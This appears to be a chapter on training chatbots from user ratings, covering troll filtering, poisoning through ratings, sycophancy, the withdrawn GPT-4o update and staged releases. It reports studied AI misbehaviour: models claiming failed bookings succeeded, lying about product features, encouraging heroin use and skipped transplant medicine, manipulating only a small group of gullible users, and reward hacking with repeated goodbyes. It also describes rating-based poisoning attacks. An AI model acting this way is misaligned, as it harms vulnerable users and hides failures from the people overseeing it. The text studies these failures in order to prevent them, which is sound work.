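A thumbs-up adds little information, because most of the bot's messages were already good. Raters judged 17.5% of unrated messages and 10.3% of liked ones to be bad. Flagging a message as inappropriate is more informative, since raters judged 54% of those messages bad, about three times the rate for unrated messages. But across all the reasons users gave for a thumbs-down, weighted by frequency, about 49% of thumbs-down went to messages the raters considered good.

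Users in adversarial conversations didn't usually give hostile feedback. Their flags were about as reliable as those in standard conversations, but their likes were less reliable. In standard conversations, 15% of unrated messages and 8% of liked ones were bad. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 23% and 19%.

The raters may be wrong in some of these disagreements, because a user who flags a reply as off topic knows what they meant to talk about, while a rater has to guess. Xu and colleagues take the high disagreement as a sign that conversational replies are hard to judge.

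### Training BlenderBot 3x on the ratings

Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to label replies as good or bad, and tested them on messages where all three paid raters agreed:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 ratings from users | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without those of suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from paid raters | 88.8% |
| Paid labels and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

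Removing suspicious users gained 1.3 percentage points, while replacing users' ratings with about a quarter as many paid labels gained 8.1. The paid labels had an advantage because paid raters also supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, the small gain from filtering suggests that most of the noise was ordinary disagreement and carelessness across many users, which removing a few trolls can't fix.

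For BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used a reward model trained on paid labels, users' ratings and existing safety datasets. They trained the chatbot to imitate the replies it labelled good. For those it labelled bad, they used a method called Cringe loss. At each token of a bad reply, the program samples an alternative from the tokens the model considers likely, and trains the model to prefer the alternative. If $s^-$ is the model's score for the token in the bad reply and $s^+$ is its score for the alternative, training minimises

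$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

Suppose a bad café reply continues "Only a" with "fool". The model gives "fool" a probability of 60%, and the program samples "lawyer", which has 20%, as the alternative. The loss is $-\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29. Unlike a plain penalty, this gives the model something to write instead of "fool". But the program might sample "clown", in which case training would replace one insult with another.

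To compare ways of using the data, the researchers trained versions of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters. They measured the share of replies that the reward model rated good, and how far the words overlapped with replies that experts had written:

| What the training added | Rated good by the reward model | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
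| Users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on new replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Imitating what users wrote made the chatbot worse, which may be one of the ways Tay went wrong. Training directly on users' ratings had mixed results. The same ratings helped more when the researchers first trained a reward model on them, since it could label every reply and average out some of the users' errors. The middle column is biased towards the last two rows, because the full reward model both supplied their labels and scored the results, but the overlap figures show the same pattern.

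The researchers gave the full 175-billion-parameter model three rounds of this training. After the first, they noticed that the reward model did not detect faults such as repeated phrases and poor punctuation, so they added rules to catch them. They also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Paid raters judged 85.3% of the original model's replies good, rising to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. In 957 public conversations, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the original.

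The 94.4% figure comes from conversations that had been safe until then. Xu and colleagues also tested the smaller versions in hostile conversations, using an updated safety classifier. In the most adversarial conversations, it classified 64.2% of the original model's replies as safe, but only 59.8% after training with the full reward model. The researchers suggest that the reward depended on many things besides safety, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe.

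Safety improved when the researchers also trained the model to change the subject. When they trained it with a single stock sentence, the model used that sentence far too often, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell to 39.7%. They therefore wrote varied sentences that named the current topic, and used Cringe loss to discourage the model from using them in safe conversations. This version gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most adversarial conversations, and the reward model still rated 90.4% of its replies good. But the classifier that judged whether replies were safe had also picked out the unsafe training examples, so human judges might have found more unsafe replies.

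### Judging each rating or the whole user

Xu and colleagues' method for removing suspicious users comes from Ju and colleagues, who had built a test called SafetyMix. In it, a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using about 200 labelled examples, roughly ten per user. Half the users label everything correctly, and half are simulated trolls. The standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.

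A filter can check each example separately. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and compares the model's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for every part and removes the labels that differ from the predictions. A filter that checks users makes the same comparison, but it counts each user's disagreements and removes all feedback from users who have too many.

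A user's history makes trolls easier to identify. Suppose the model's predictions are right 80% of the time. An honest user's labels then disagree with 20% of them, and a standard troll's with 68%. Based on one disagreement alone, there is a 23% chance that the user is honest. But over ten labels, an honest user averages two disagreements and a troll nearly seven. Removing anyone with five or more disagreements catches 94% of trolls and only 3% of honest users.

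Ju and colleagues compared the filters on several kinds of troll. The figures are the finished classifier's error rates:

| Method | No trolls | Usually gives the wrong label | Calls everything safe | Often labels at random | Sends only subtle unsafe messages and calls them safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Judge each example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
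| Judge each user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Judge users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Judging both users and examples reduced the error from 31% to 12% for standard trolls, close to the 8% reached with perfect removal. Even perfect removal didn't bring the error back to 4%, because it left less training data. Judging users alone did worse than judging examples alone. Removing a troll who gives the wrong label 80% of the time also discards the 20% of their labels that are correct, and if a troll stays under the limit for removal, all their false labels stay in the data.

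A softer version never removes a whole user automatically. It gives each label a trust score

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$$

where $f$ is how well this label fits the model's prediction, $g$ is the average fit of the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha=0.5$, a doubtful label with a fit of 0.5 scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.8, but only 0.35 if they average 0.2. This version reached 15% with standard trolls and left the error at 4% when everyone was honest.

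Ju and colleagues also tested the approach on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages helped to identify the poor ones. This supports the principle, but the test covered bad messages rather than false ratings, so it didn't measure how well the approach would clean up thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

No filter worked against the last kind of troll in the table, which Ju and colleagues call a gaslight troll. These trolls send only unsafe messages, worded so that the danger is hard to spot, and label them all safe. The data contain few correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model used to check labels learns to classify them as safe too. The trolls' labels then match its predictions and pass, while correct labels from honest users can look suspicious. Removing labels raised the error from 21% to at least 28%. A deployed chatbot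 may have the same problem whenever users don't report unsafe messages and the training program counts the lack of a report as approval.

The other results may not carry over to a live chatbot either. Half of the users in these tests were trolls, the training set was tiny, and the classifier trained only once. Ju and colleagues did not study whether errors would build up over repeated updates. A real troll could also earn trust by rating honestly for a week.

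### Honest users with unusual views

These filters use disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith, but honest people disagree with the majority too. Someone whose relatives routinely invest in one another's businesses might find the cautious café reply cold and give it a thumbs-down every time.

When all the users in SafetyMix were honest, filtering by removal raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%. This seemingly small increase is an average and doesn't show whose labels the filter removed. With standard trolls present, only 54% of the examples that the combined filter removed should have been removed.

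Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users belong to a community whose honest ratings disagree with the model's predictions half the time. The rule that removes anyone with five disagreements in ten would remove 62% of them and 3% of everyone else. Their share of the training data would fall from 5% to 2%. The next model would learn less about what they want, so its predictions would disagree with their ratings more often, and the filter would remove more of them.

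A team can reduce this risk by filtering only where there is a fairly clear right answer, such as whether a message contains a threat, and leaving matters of taste alone. It can give less weight to ratings from users it doubts instead of discarding them, and have people review a sample of the ratings it does remove. It can also use unusual preferences only in conversations with the person who expressed them. Ju and colleagues suggest that engaged users could settle disputed cases, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, but they did not test this.

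### Poisoning through ratings

*Poisoning* means deliberately putting misleading examples into a model's training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user can cause lasting changes in a model's behaviour towards everyone, using only prompts, upvotes and downvotes. The changes in the experiments included invented facts, less secure code and plausible but false financial news. Training on ratings can therefore alter what a model presents as true, as well as its tone.

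Research on other preference data has reached similar conclusions. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which small amounts of poisoned data made models less helpful, harmless and truthful, and reports that larger models were not inherently more resistant. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned a tenth of the preference pairs. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of those pairs, but produced the unwanted behaviour in only 30% and 7% of tests on new prompts. Even a 7% rate would affect a great many messages on a busy service.

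One defence is to limit how much each person's ratings count. Suppose 100 honest users rate the café insult and five of them press thumbs-up, so its average reward is 0.05. One troll then adds 200 thumbs-up, which raises the average to 0.68. That is above the baseline of 0.5 used earlier, so training would make the insult more likely. If each user counts only once, the troll raises the average only to 0.06. But if the troll has 100 accounts, or 99 friends who help, the average rises to 0.53 and the attack succeeds despite the limit. The team also needs to look for groups of accounts that behave alike and for sudden bursts of similar ratings.

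A filter that compares ratings with a model's predictions is least useful against invented facts. The model may correctly predict that an insult is bad, but it has little basis for rejecting a plausible claim about an obscure company. The team needs another source to check whether an answer is true, since ratings can show only whether users liked it.

### Sincere feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

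Users' follow-up messages may provide more feedback than buttons do, but they are also hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these messages in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models. Requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. The researchers read examples and found that users often praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on this praise rewards unsafe replies even though the praise is sincere.

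Liu and colleagues also trained two models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give more replies like those users had praised and fewer like those they had criticised. Vicuna scored about the same on a set of short questions, but its score on a harder set fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral improved clearly with WildChat but only slightly with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

One message can contain several kinds of feedback, which makes filtering harder. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes SLIFT, a method that separates them. Suppose the café user writes, "The loan rate is 8%, not 6%. Use a football comparison. And what should we call the place?" The correction applies to any good answer to the original question, so SLIFT uses it to change the model's default behaviour. The football comparison suits only some conversations, so a second component learns when to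 add that kind of refinement. The question about the name is a new request, so SLIFT doesn't train on it.

About 38% of the parts of real users' feedback gave no reliable direction for improvement. After training on the rest, a 14-billion-parameter model followed instructions correctly in 69.7% of tests, up from about 65.9%. The score fell to 57.6% when the researchers removed the examples that teach the second component to leave a good answer alone. Sorting feedback this way doesn't establish that a correction is true, so a hostile user who confidently gives the wrong loan rate could still change the default.

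The paper also gives reason to be cautious about results with simulated users. Another language model judged the feedback fully usable in 97% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50% of tasks with real users.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed the effects of misread feedback over many updates, though with simulated users. A model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true results, the model's exam score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after receiving the user's reaction, its score reached about 52 on day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

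In other trials, a separate model used the customer's reaction to grade each attempt. An early version counted polite replies as approval. After the shopping model failed to buy anything, one customer wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the grading model gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs were trained on one to three such messages on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

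Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%, but missed more real acceptances. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to those given the true results. By day 60, the average had fallen to about the level of a model that judged itself. The lessons were still accurate, and Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few of them.

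A large service that trains on thousands of examples at a time is unlikely to collapse because of three polite messages, and most of what the small model learned and lost was how to complete a purchase. But across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). When a team can't tell approval from politeness, discarding a small stream of feedback may therefore be safer than using it.

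In a customer-service test, 80% of the attempts that the judge chose as lessons were failures, even though it interpreted the simulated customers' thanks correctly. The customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked, so they thanked it even when it had not. Removing hostile and careless users would not have helped, because these customers were sincere.

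## Choosing a reward that does not teach the model to flatter or manipulate

The café user who presses thumbs-up for flattery is rating what they can see, as were the simulated customers who thanked an agent for work it hadn't done. The rating measures whether users approve of a reply, but whether the reply benefits them depends on what happens afterwards. Training on approval therefore helps users only as long as approval and benefit rise together.

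In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where they could measure both. A chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a full table of features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked what they needed. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a $400 product would have met their needs scored 0.8. A language model played the shoppers and chose which of two conversations had served them better.

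When the shoppers judged the conversations straight away, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but their true benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, though neither did. The false claim increased the chatbot's reward because the shopper gave the rating before the television arrived.

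Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes *sycophancy* as a pattern in which an AI model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Flattery is the most familiar form, but the false claim about the televisions also fits that description.

### What each signal rewards by mistake

A team can reward other things besides thumbs-up, but each signal can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted:

| Signal | What it can reward by mistake |
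|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Flattery, agreement and confident false claims; it can also punish justified refusals and bad news |
| Cheerful next message | Relentless positivity and avoidance of serious subjects |
| Longer conversation | Provocation and unnecessary questions |
| Return visits | Dependence on the chatbot, or problems left half solved |
| Task outcome | Shortcuts that pass the check, or avoiding hard tasks, as Cursor's coding model did |
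| Later satisfaction or regret | Advice whose harm appears only after the rating, or bad advice that happened to turn out well |

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these signals using BlenderBot's recorded conversations. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which replies would produce it. A 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program picked the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

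| The program picked replies likely to make the user... | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary replies, for comparison) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| write back at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| write at least 5 words with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| write at least 5 words with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

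Rewarding replies that got any answer from the user made the chatbot more controversial, possibly because provoked users write back. Crowdworkers liked the replies chosen to draw long answers best, although more of them were unfriendly. A team that looked only at preferences would therefore have chosen answer length as the reward. Choosing replies likely to draw joyful answers halved the share of controversial ones, but Pang and colleagues note that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid discussing injustice or a user's bad day.

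Return visits happen later than a user's first reaction to a reply, but they don't show that the chatbot helped. People will return if they can't make a decision without it, and may not return once it has solved their problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether new users of Meta's AI chatbot were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day replies that a user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, because people who already like a chatbot probably press more hearts and also return more often.

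### How a model learned to deceive and manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what repeated training does when some users reward harmful replies. They used simulated users in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by a language model:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
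|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but only the chatbot sees the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful | The chatbot's replies after they had done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, which made users likelier to go ahead |
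| Politics: the user's question reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with support for political violence |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and a second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. This method can learn from separate likes and dislikes, the kind of feedback most chatbots collect, while some other methods need two replies to the same message. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

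Before training, the model behaved acceptably almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour, which became more extreme as training continued. It learned this through ordinary exploration, without any instruction to lie or manipulate, because slightly more encouraging replies earned better ratings.

In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called a small hit "a great idea". In another, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The model suggested "a little break" and congratulated the patient when they reported feeling wonderful. The model got a higher rating because the patient felt good, long before any organ damage could have affected that rating.

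### Targeting 2% of users

In those runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic for therapy. They therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and others who approved of sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot.

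Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving normally with everyone else. The researchers showed this by giving it the same message with two user profiles. In the message, a restaurant owner called Mateo wrote that he had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wanted to stop. When his profile described him as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When it described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

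Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to harmful flattery, approving of it 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. Other users approve of the flattery 60% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time. Training on average approval then favours a model that flatters the vulnerable users and gives everyone else honest advice.

| Policy | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Average approval | Harmful replies |
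|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Harmful flattery for everyone | 60% | 90% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Harmful flattery for the vulnerable only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% | 2% |

Flattering everyone would lose too much approval, but flattering only the vulnerable users gives the highest average approval. In that case, 98% of replies are honest, but every vulnerable user gets a harmful one. Someone who reads 100 random replies has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the dangerous subject comes up in only a tenth of the vulnerable users' conversations, the harmful share falls to 0.2%, and flattering them still raises average approval, by 0.1 points.

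The model can learn to target gameable users even when no profile describes them as gullible. In further tests, half the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clue that identified them. In one version, profiles showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this even faster. In other versions there were no profiles, and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. The model then also used what people wrote next. It gave harmful replies in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Removing the memory feature would therefore not have prevented the manipulation, and without profiles, some of the harm reached users who had never rewarded it. But because half the users were gameable in these tests, they don't show that a model can find such faint clues when only 2% of users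 are gameable.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed published safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. They did make the model look safer on standard tests, where lower scores are better:

| Therapy model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Toxicity |
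|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| All users gameable, safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The model trained with safety examples scored better than the original, but it still encouraged harmful habits. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original because the test questions contained none of the clues it had learned to respond to.

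Next, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the tool failed to find tickets for *Swan Lake*, the model told a user who worried about being bored that the ballet's slower pace "might not be for everyone". The filter had access to the error message, and its instructions defined hiding errors from users as deception, but it still let many such replies through. Users may never learn why the chatbot talked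 them out of going, whereas they will discover a false booking when they arrive at the theatre.

The filter detected the overt harm in the therapy and politics settings much better. But the model still learned to behave harmfully there, even though most of the remaining training examples were borderline cases that the filter classified as harmless. Removing the worst examples therefore doesn't ensure that the finished model will be no more harmful than the examples it trained on.

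The researchers also let the models write private reasoning before replying. The models often used it to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded, so a team can't rely on a model's explanations to find manipulation.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Williams and colleagues used simulation to compare remedies under the same conditions without encouraging a real person to take heroin. They showed that if enough ratings reward harm, an ordinary training method can teach a model to behave harmfully and to direct that behaviour at a small group.

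The study can't be used to estimate how many real users give such ratings, because the researchers chose the 2% figure and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm. The booking tool also failed every time, and harmful actions consistently led to higher ratings, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

The simulated users also rated every conversation. On a service with BlenderBot 3's traffic and rating rate, 2% of users would supply about 23 ratings a day, mostly on harmless subjects, so the model might not learn the pattern. A service with hundreds of millions of users would collect far more of these ratings.

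Williams and colleagues cite another study in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead real evaluators on lower-stakes tasks. They expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that trained on user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the training caused those replies.

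### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT after releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

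The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

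OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated these causes, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally taught its models, so this was probably not the first time the company had used them.

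The pre-release tests missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Flattery also raises these measures if users like it, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that user approval had helped to create.

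The model in this episode was updated periodically rather than live, so stopping live updates would not have prevented the problem. The reward can go wrong however often the model is updated. But the company could undo the release because it had a fixed earlier version.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction. These commitments address the failures it described, but the two statements contain no results from them.

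### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of user approval more clearly, because they trained three versions that differed only in how much weight approval received. They measured approval by the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to replies, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. Jaques and colleagues had found votes too sparse to train on well, but Meta had enough traffic to collect 100,000 hearts, which takes roughly 100 million messages at that rate.

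The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores on a fixed set of prompts had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often users gave hearts during live tests. A team can therefore largely predict users' approval of a new version before they see it. But the reward model also learned that users seldom give hearts to refusals, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to counter this.

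They then trained the three versions of the chatbot, varying the weight on hearts while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In live use, each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model trained on experts' preferences.

| Weight on hearts | Heart rate in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
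| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The claim in the paper's introduction that training kept the model helpful and safe is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. A 9.7% increase is about 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

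The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to end conversations early. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. The model had learned to imitate the endings of pleasant conversations, because people often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

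These goodbyes were the most visible form of reward hacking, but they probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 21 of the 280 additional hearts per million. The more positive tone is a more likely cause of the rest.

Hearts may also reflect a narrow set of tastes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used summaries of 5,000 ChatGPT users' conversations to infer their preferences. About 85% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 5% a casual, friendly one. Meta's users may differ, but a reward based on the one reply in a thousand that gets a heart could change the tone for many people who never press the button.

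### Combining approval with separate scores

Penalising replies that a harm score flags reduces the incentive to manipulate. In the invented example, harmful flattery raises a vulnerable user's approval from 0.4 to 0.9, so a penalty above 0.5 removes the incentive if the score flags every such reply. If it flags only 30% of them, the penalty has to exceed about 1.7.

These thresholds don't depend on how many users are vulnerable, because the total gain and the total penalty both grow with the size of the group. A limit on average harm would protect these users no better than it protected the people in crisis in the earlier example, and a 2% limit would let the model harm every one of them. A penalty on each harmful reply therefore protects a small group better than a limit on the overall rate.

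Han and colleagues combined three scores but used each on a different set of prompts. They used the heart score on prompts from the chatbot's users and the safety score on prompts written to provoke harmful replies. A manipulative answer to an ordinary user's question could therefore earn a high heart score without directly receiving a safety penalty. Scoring every reply on all three would prevent this. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, which should discourage the model from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

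### Capping the weight of user signals

A team can also limit how much approval counts. Give it a weight $w$ and a separate quality score the remaining $1-w$. If flattery raises approval by 0.5 and lowers the quality score by $q$, it still pays when

$$0.5\,w > (1-w)\,q$$

With $w = 0.3$, flattery increases the reward if it lowers quality by less than 0.21. With $w = 0.1$, it does so only if the drop is less than 0.056. The lower weight therefore makes the model respond to smaller drops in quality, but no positive weight prevents harm that the quality score misses completely.

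Meta's results fit this pattern. At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, though replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The GPT-4o case adds a difficulty, because several modest changes can together weaken the main reward. The team therefore has to check the balance of rewards in the combined update as well as the size of each new signal.

### Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating

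Liang and colleagues' remedy was to show the simulated shopper the outcome of the conversation before asking them to rate it. A language model worked out what the shopper would buy and whether it met their needs. The simulated outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could no longer make a television's resolution look better by lying about it.

With this change, satisfaction and true benefit both rose during training, and true benefit ended above zero. The trained model did better on general tests of truthfulness than a model trained on immediate ratings, which did worse than the original model. The researchers report that their method also improved both measures in an online study with people.

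A product table makes this kind of outcome easy to simulate, but there is no such table for the café's future. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, as long as the chatbot can't influence the simulation. But if the simulator overestimates how well cafés do in general, it can still teach the model to recommend them.

Real delayed ratings avoid that error, but the delay must be long enough for the harm to appear. The transplant patient felt wonderful after skipping the medicine, so a rating collected that evening would have rewarded the dangerous advice even more. A rating collected a year later would be more informative, but few users would answer, and those the advice harmed most might be the least likely to. The team would also have replaced the model many times by then. Delayed ratings therefore work better for purchases and bookings,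 whose results arrive within days, than for advice about health or savings.

### Checking the results for each group of users

A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users. If the model harms users in a tenth of that group's conversations, reviewers will find about two cases. If they sampled 1,000 conversations from that group instead, they would find about 100.

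This works only if the team knows which groups to compare, and nobody would think to compare users who like red with users who like blue. Reviewers can instead send the same message with different user profiles and compare the answers, as Williams and colleagues did with Mateo. They can also start with the kinds of conversation where approval has risen most. At Meta, those were role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially open to influence.

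The reviewers need to see more than the conversation, because a false booking confirmation looks like good service without the error message. Reviewers should also test the model on conversations like those in training, because general tests may not contain the clues that trigger harmful behaviour.

User profiles can help a team detect harm, but they can also teach the model to cause it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a reward model that reads a summary of each user's preferences before it scores replies to them. This improved the personalisation score by 8.3 points compared with a general reward. But if the summary says that someone likes reassurance, such a reward may favour telling them what they want to hear. Hiding profiles from every score could let harm go undetected. In some of Williams and colleagues' milder settings, such as overspending, the model that judged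 harm counted encouragement as harmful only when it was shown that the user was gullible. A team could therefore let the harm score use the whole profile, and limit the approval score to preferences about length and format.

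## Testing, releasing and withdrawing each new version

Even a carefully designed reward can produce a bad model. The team therefore needs to test each checkpoint before many people use it, and to have a quick way of withdrawing it. A cautious release has up to six stages:

| Stage | Who receives the new version's replies | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed safety tests | Testers only | Known faults that have returned | Faults nobody has written a test for |
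| 2. Trial on copied traffic | Reviewers only | Changes in how the model answers current messages | Users' reactions, and where the conversation goes next |
| 3. Small release | Perhaps 1% to 5% of users | Faults that develop over a conversation, and technical failures | Rare faults and delayed harm |
| 4. Comparison with the old version | The same small group | Large changes in common faults | Small changes, unless the trial is long |
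| 5. Wider release | 10% of users, then half, then everyone | Some rarer faults, and faults that affect small groups | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| 6. Restoration of the last good checkpoint, if needed | Nobody | Nothing new, but it ends the exposure | Harm already done |

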